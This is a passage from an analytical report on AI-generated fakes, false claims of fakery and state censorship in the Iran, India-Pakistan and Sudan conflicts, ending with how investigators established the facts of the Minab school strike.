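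The order of events fits this explanation only loosely. Trump had attacked broadcasters over their licences long before the war, and Carr issued his warning the day before the AI accusation. The fakes may have given Trump a new justification for threats he would have made anyway. His government had also closed most of the offices that monitored foreign influence operations, so it had fewer officials to identify fake Iranian videos.

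The threats were more limited than they sounded. The press freedom group CPJ (2026) notes that the FCC does not regulate cable or streaming news, that individual stations hold licences rather than networks, and that revoking one over editorial content would be unheard of. A threat can still work if a station's owners would rather drop a story than pay lawyers. Broadcasters also could not dismiss Carr's warning as one official's opinion, because Trump said he was "thrilled" by it (Bloomberg Law, *Trump ‘Thrilled’ With FCC’s Carr Warning Networks on Coverage*, 2026). Nobody appears to have measured whether the threats changed coverage or lowered anyone's trust in the government or the news.

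CPJ documented press freedom violations related to war coverage not only in Iran, Israel and the Palestinian territories, but also in ten other countries in the region. In the United Arab Emirates, where Iranian strikes hit Dubai, some German influencers said they had deleted posts because they did not know what the rules allowed. Outsiders then asked whether somebody was paying the influencers who kept saying that Dubai was safe. This is a small example of how link 3 could work, with speech restrictions making even sincere reassurance look paid for.

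### Sorting true accusations from false ones

An accusation of fakery can be disinformation, a mistake or a useful correction, and the best-documented cases from the first weeks of the war include all three. The number of accusations is therefore a poor measure of the liar's dividend unless someone checks each one.

| What people saw | Who called it fake | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian boats attacking tankers | Trump said the boats did not exist | False: Reuters verified the images |
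| USS Abraham Lincoln burning | Trump | True |
| Crowds in Tehran for the new supreme leader | Trump and an X account | False for the crowds and the *New York Times* photograph, unclear for the images Trump meant |
| Ruins of the Minab school | X users, who said it was Peshawar | False: DW confirmed the footage |
| Photographs of Minab victims | Opposition and diaspora accounts | False: investigators authenticated them |
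| Graves for the Minab children, as shared by Sultana | Full Fact | True |
| Blood-spattered schoolbag | Spanish fact-checkers | True |
| A press conference by Netanyahu | Social media accounts | False: the broadcast was genuine |

The true accusations came mostly from people who used methods others could repeat, such as looking for an AI company's hidden watermark or asking a forensic expert. Trump's correct claim about the carrier is the exception, but he had access to information from the navy. The false accusations relied on appearance, political suspicion or a chatbot's answer. Fact-checkers examined these cases because they were prominent, so the table doesn't show what proportion of accusations online are false.

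The rumour that Netanyahu had died shows how hard it can be to dispel a false claim that a video is fake. After his office released a low-quality video on 13 March, users claimed to see six fingers on one of his hands and concluded that he was dead. Public education had taught people to look for extra fingers, a common flaw in older AI images. Netanyahu released several more videos to show that he was alive, but some people kept speculating. More videos from a government do little to persuade someone who already believes it can fake them.

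### Satellite pictures and payments for fakes

Satellite images are one way to check a government's account without entering the country. They show whether a building is still standing and how close it was to a military target. During the war, commercial satellite companies restricted access to their images of the Middle East. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual investigations at the *Guardian*, told the Reuters Institute that the restrictions significantly delayed verification.

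Armies have a legitimate interest in such limits, because an attacker can use a fresh picture of a damaged airbase to decide whether to strike again. But the limits also make a forged satellite image harder to disprove while it is still news. When the Tehran Times posted a forged image of a destroyed radar, the most direct rebuttal would have been a real picture of the same site taken after the supposed strike. If companies release that picture only weeks later, the forgery circulates for longer without that rebuttal.

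Early in March, X announced that users who posted AI-made videos of armed conflict without disclosing it would lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they did it again. This could deter people who post fake videos of missile strikes for money, and Ward reports that some of the false material came from people seeking clicks and revenue. But it gives state newspapers and embassies no reason to stop, and it does not address recycled footage or false claims that a real video is AI-made. The policy also came from a company rather than a state, and a fall in undisclosed AI videos from paid accounts would not show whether state-linked videos had also declined.

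### What carried over from June 2025

Iran and Israel had fought a shorter war in June 2025, and several tactics appeared in both wars. That year the Tehran Times posted a video of "Doomsday in Tel Aviv" from a TikTok account specialising in AI-made scenes of destruction. Factnameh's *The First AI War* reports that the newspaper left the post up after fact-checkers had exposed it. Nine months later the newspaper posted the false satellite images.

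Iranian state television also broadcast an AI-made image of an Israeli F-35 fighter that Iran had supposedly shot down. Officials and state media repeated the claim for weeks. When state television withdrew the claim on 10 July 2025, it called the story a "Zionist psychological operation", falsely blaming Israel for something the broadcaster itself had spread. Viewers who accepted this explanation had no reason to trust the broadcaster less, which would weaken link 3, but they had a new reason to suspect foreign deception.

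People also wrongly called real images fake before the 2026 war. On 13 June 2025, the first day of the earlier war, Factnameh expected to find old pictures passed off as new, but instead found many genuine images from Tehran, some of which were wrongly called fake. For example, users claimed that a photograph of a body in the rubble came from Syria. The AI fakes appeared after Iran had retaliated, so they cannot explain the doubt on the first day.

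Experts disagreed about whether AI had been used in at least one important video, which showed an Israeli strike in the Tajrish district of Tehran. Independent reports had confirmed the strike and the casualties. A group of forensic specialists that WITNESS coordinates found signs of AI in the video, while BBC Verify and Hany Farid found no conclusive evidence of it. Factnameh describes what seems to be the same video as authentic and says that many people dismissed it as regime propaganda. Ordinary viewers could hardly settle the question when specialists disagreed, but they could still learn from other evidence that the strike had happened.

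Israel's side also had a precedent in the 2025 war, when its foreign minister posted a video of the blast at Evin Prison that was probably made with AI. A covert network had spread the video within minutes of the attack. The most obvious changes by 2026 were in scale and in the state response. Iran's near-total blackout lasted a few days in 2025 and more than a month in 2026. The American threats against broadcasters had no counterpart in the earlier war.

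This continuity is limited evidence for a loop, because the same governments fought again with better AI tools and with the United States involved from the start. They would probably have used more AI fakes even if nobody's trust had changed. A loop would require the first war to have affected the second, for example by making Iranians who had learned about the F-35 lie quicker to dismiss genuine pictures in 2026. Factnameh's account of public suspicion fits this idea, but no one questioned the same people in both wars.

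### India and Pakistan in May 2025

A month before that first Iran war, India and Pakistan fought for four days. Gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April, and India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India launched strikes on 7 May, and the two sides agreed a ceasefire on 10 May. Both governments run large official media operations, and private television channels in both countries compete to report news first.

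Fakes helped both sides. Several Indian news outlets used an AI-altered video in which Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets. Indian channels also falsely reported, with no AI involved, that their navy had attacked the port of Karachi. In Pakistan, the foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, relied on a fake front page when he told the Senate that the British *Daily Telegraph* had called his country's air force the undisputed king of the skies. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* exposed the mistake, so part of the domestic press could still correct a minister a few days after the fighting.

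India responded by ordering X to block more than 8,000 accounts in the country, including some belonging to international news organisations. X complied but objected publicly, saying that in most cases the government had not specified which posts broke the law. India also blocked the website of The Wire, an independent Indian outlet, over an article about a CNN report that Pakistan had shot down an Indian Rafale jet. Access returned after The Wire took the article down.

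On 31 May Anil Chauhan, India's most senior military officer, acknowledged that the country had lost aircraft but did not say how many. Readers could now see that the government had restricted reporting on a subject where the broad claim, that India had lost aircraft, was true, even if particular accounts contained errors. According to link 3, this should lower trust. But many Indians may have accepted the earlier silence as a military necessity, and nobody compared their trust before and after the admission.

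Pakistan, by contrast, lifted one restriction on the day India attacked, restoring access to X, which it had blocked since February 2024. Its government presumably wanted citizens to help argue its case against India. Restoring access also let more people spread rumours on the platform.

Each government also had a unit that labelled claims as fake. The Indian unit, PIB Fact Check, correctly pointed out that a picture of a crashed jet came from an accident in 2021. The correction was useful, but a reader could easily have concluded that India had lost no aircraft. A government fact-checker can mislead people without issuing a single false verdict if it checks only the enemy's claims. If each side makes 20 false claims and an official unit correctly exposes 15, all of them the enemy's, its verdicts are 100 per cent accurate, but someone who relies on it will think that only the enemy lies.

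In September 2024, the Bombay High Court had already struck down a rule over concerns about the state judging what is true. The rule would have let a government fact-check unit identify false content about the government's own business, and platforms that kept such content online would have faced legal risks. The ruling did not stop the unit from publishing its opinions, or the government from using other powers to block accounts. Independent fact-checkers also make mistakes, but they have less reason than a government to hide military losses, such as the loss of a jet.

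### Perceived deepfakes in Sudan

Sudan's civil war provides evidence of how people respond when a politician falsely dismisses a recording as AI-generated. The war broke out in April 2023 between the army, under Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) analysed the most-liked comments on two posts on X. One post, from March 2024, presented an AI-generated recording in which Burhan seemed to order an attack on civilians. In the other, from July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol falsely claimed that a genuine leaked recording of him was AI-generated.

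Of 106 comments on the forged recording, 82 per cent expressed distrust and 9 per cent trust. Of 105 comments on Ardol's post, 91 per cent rejected his claim and 2 per cent accepted it. The public appeared to recognise both deceptions.

People's reasons for doubting the forgery are less reassuring. Mohamed assigned each distrustful comment up to three reasons. Distrust of the person who posted the recording made up 37 per cent of these reasons, while references to AI or fabrication made up only 10 per cent. Many commenters also defended Burhan or his army. Mohamed concludes that people judged mainly by the source and their political loyalties, not by any skill at detecting AI.

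The "distrust" category also included comments from people who believed the recording but disputed the caption. Based on the published percentages, about 24 of the 87 distrustful comments were of this kind. One argued that the army was right to use the buildings mentioned, since its enemies would bomb them anyway. If these are added to the 10 trusting comments, roughly a third of all comments accepted either the fake audio or the story built on it. The same recording might have been much more effective if it had been posted from a more popular account.

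Ardol's critics paid more attention to the recording itself. About 45 of the 96 who rejected his claim argued that AI could not have produced the recording, citing overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. Others relied on his reputation, and one said that nobody would bother to fake the voice of someone so unimportant. Overlapping voices were a reasonable argument against AI in 2023, but that argument becomes weaker as AI improves, so more people might now believe the same excuse.

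False claims that videos were AI-made convinced more people when people wanted to believe them. Early in the war, supporters of the army said Hemedti was dead and that the videos showing him alive were AI-made. The Sudanese fact-checking group Beam Reports later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour began. About 53 per cent thought it was real, and the rest thought it was fake or were unsure. Many Sudanese hated Hemedti or hoped his death would end the war, while few had any reason to want Ardol's excuse to be true.

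Mohamed's samples are small and not random, and each result comes from one post. She excluded another deepfake post because its footage had already been labelled as fake, and she excluded posts about Hemedti's death because the first one was hard to trace and opinion had shifted over time. She chose the most-liked comments, removed those with profanity and classified the rest by judgement. People who comment on X are likely to be more political than those who only read, and X's algorithm may have shown each post to a particular faction. The figures describe the most popular replies to two posts and don't measure what Sudanese people in general believed.

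The Sudanese state also spread false information while it could punish others for doing so. National television broadcast an AI-made recording of Hemedti plotting with civilian politicians as genuine, after it had already been declared a fake. Sudanese law allowed prison or flogging for online falsehoods that diminish "the prestige of the state". Mohamed's interviewees describe a long-standing distrust of the media, to the point that people accuse fact-checkers of bias when a verdict goes against their side. Few actual deepfakes were in circulation, so this distrust probably comes more from decades of censorship and propaganda than from AI.

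### Which links the wars document

Public records from the Iran war and the conflict between India and Pakistan document link 1 in the form of talk and doubt, including mistaken doubt about genuine footage. They also document link 2, in measures ranging from Iran's filming ban to India's blocking orders. Link 3 remains inferred in every case because, although censorship gave people good reasons for distrust, nobody measured how much distrust it added.

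For link 4, the records contain many false claims of fakery made in places where trust was already low. The best evidence that earlier state conduct made such claims more believable comes from Iran. In Sudan, low trust had the opposite effect, because people distrusted Ardol too much to accept his excuse. The records of harsher state responses are harder to interpret, because governments at war censor the press whether or not the public trusts them. The records show no complete round of the loop in any war.

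### Establishing the facts about Minab

Alimardani and Rigot (2026) write in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that AI offers every side in a war a chance to exchange "documented reality for permanent doubt". In Minab, doubt spread quickly, but investigators still established most of the important facts. They used several methods that don't depend on judging whether a picture looks real. An investigator writing in New Lines Magazine began by taking screenshots from the first video of the school and searching for earlier copies, which would have shown that the footage was old. Others matched the buildings to satellite images and found Farsi signs identifying two nearby Revolutionary Guard buildings.

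Finding out who was responsible took about two weeks and depended partly on American officials willing to talk. On 11 March the *New York Times* reported that an American Tomahawk missile had hit the school because the military had used outdated target data. An official later told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school up to seven years earlier, but that the information had not reached the people choosing targets. Amnesty International USA also held the American military responsible.

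Identifying the dead took longer because researchers could not enter Iran, few civilians could get online, and families feared punishment for talking to foreigners. About four months after the strike, Airwars had confirmed the identities of 157 people, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. By then *GT investigates* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, had reported a tentative agreement to end the fighting.

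The official account was slower still. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported that members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings on 13 July. DeCamp (2026), citing Bloomberg in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, reported that in October officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections. In 2021, by contrast, the Pentagon admitted within a month that it had killed ten civilians in a drone strike in Kabul. On 17 November, without waiting for the report, the lawyers Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, used the available evidence to examine whether the attack had violated the laws of war.

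AI fakes account for only part of these delays. Sam Dubberley, who heads digital investigations at Human Rights Watch, told the Reuters Institute that fakes had not fundamentally changed his team's work, but "it slows us down". Investigators preserving evidence for a future trial now have to show not only where and when an image was taken but also that it is not synthetic. The longest delays over Minab came from Iran's restrictions and the Pentagon's silence, which would have obstructed investigators even without any fakes.
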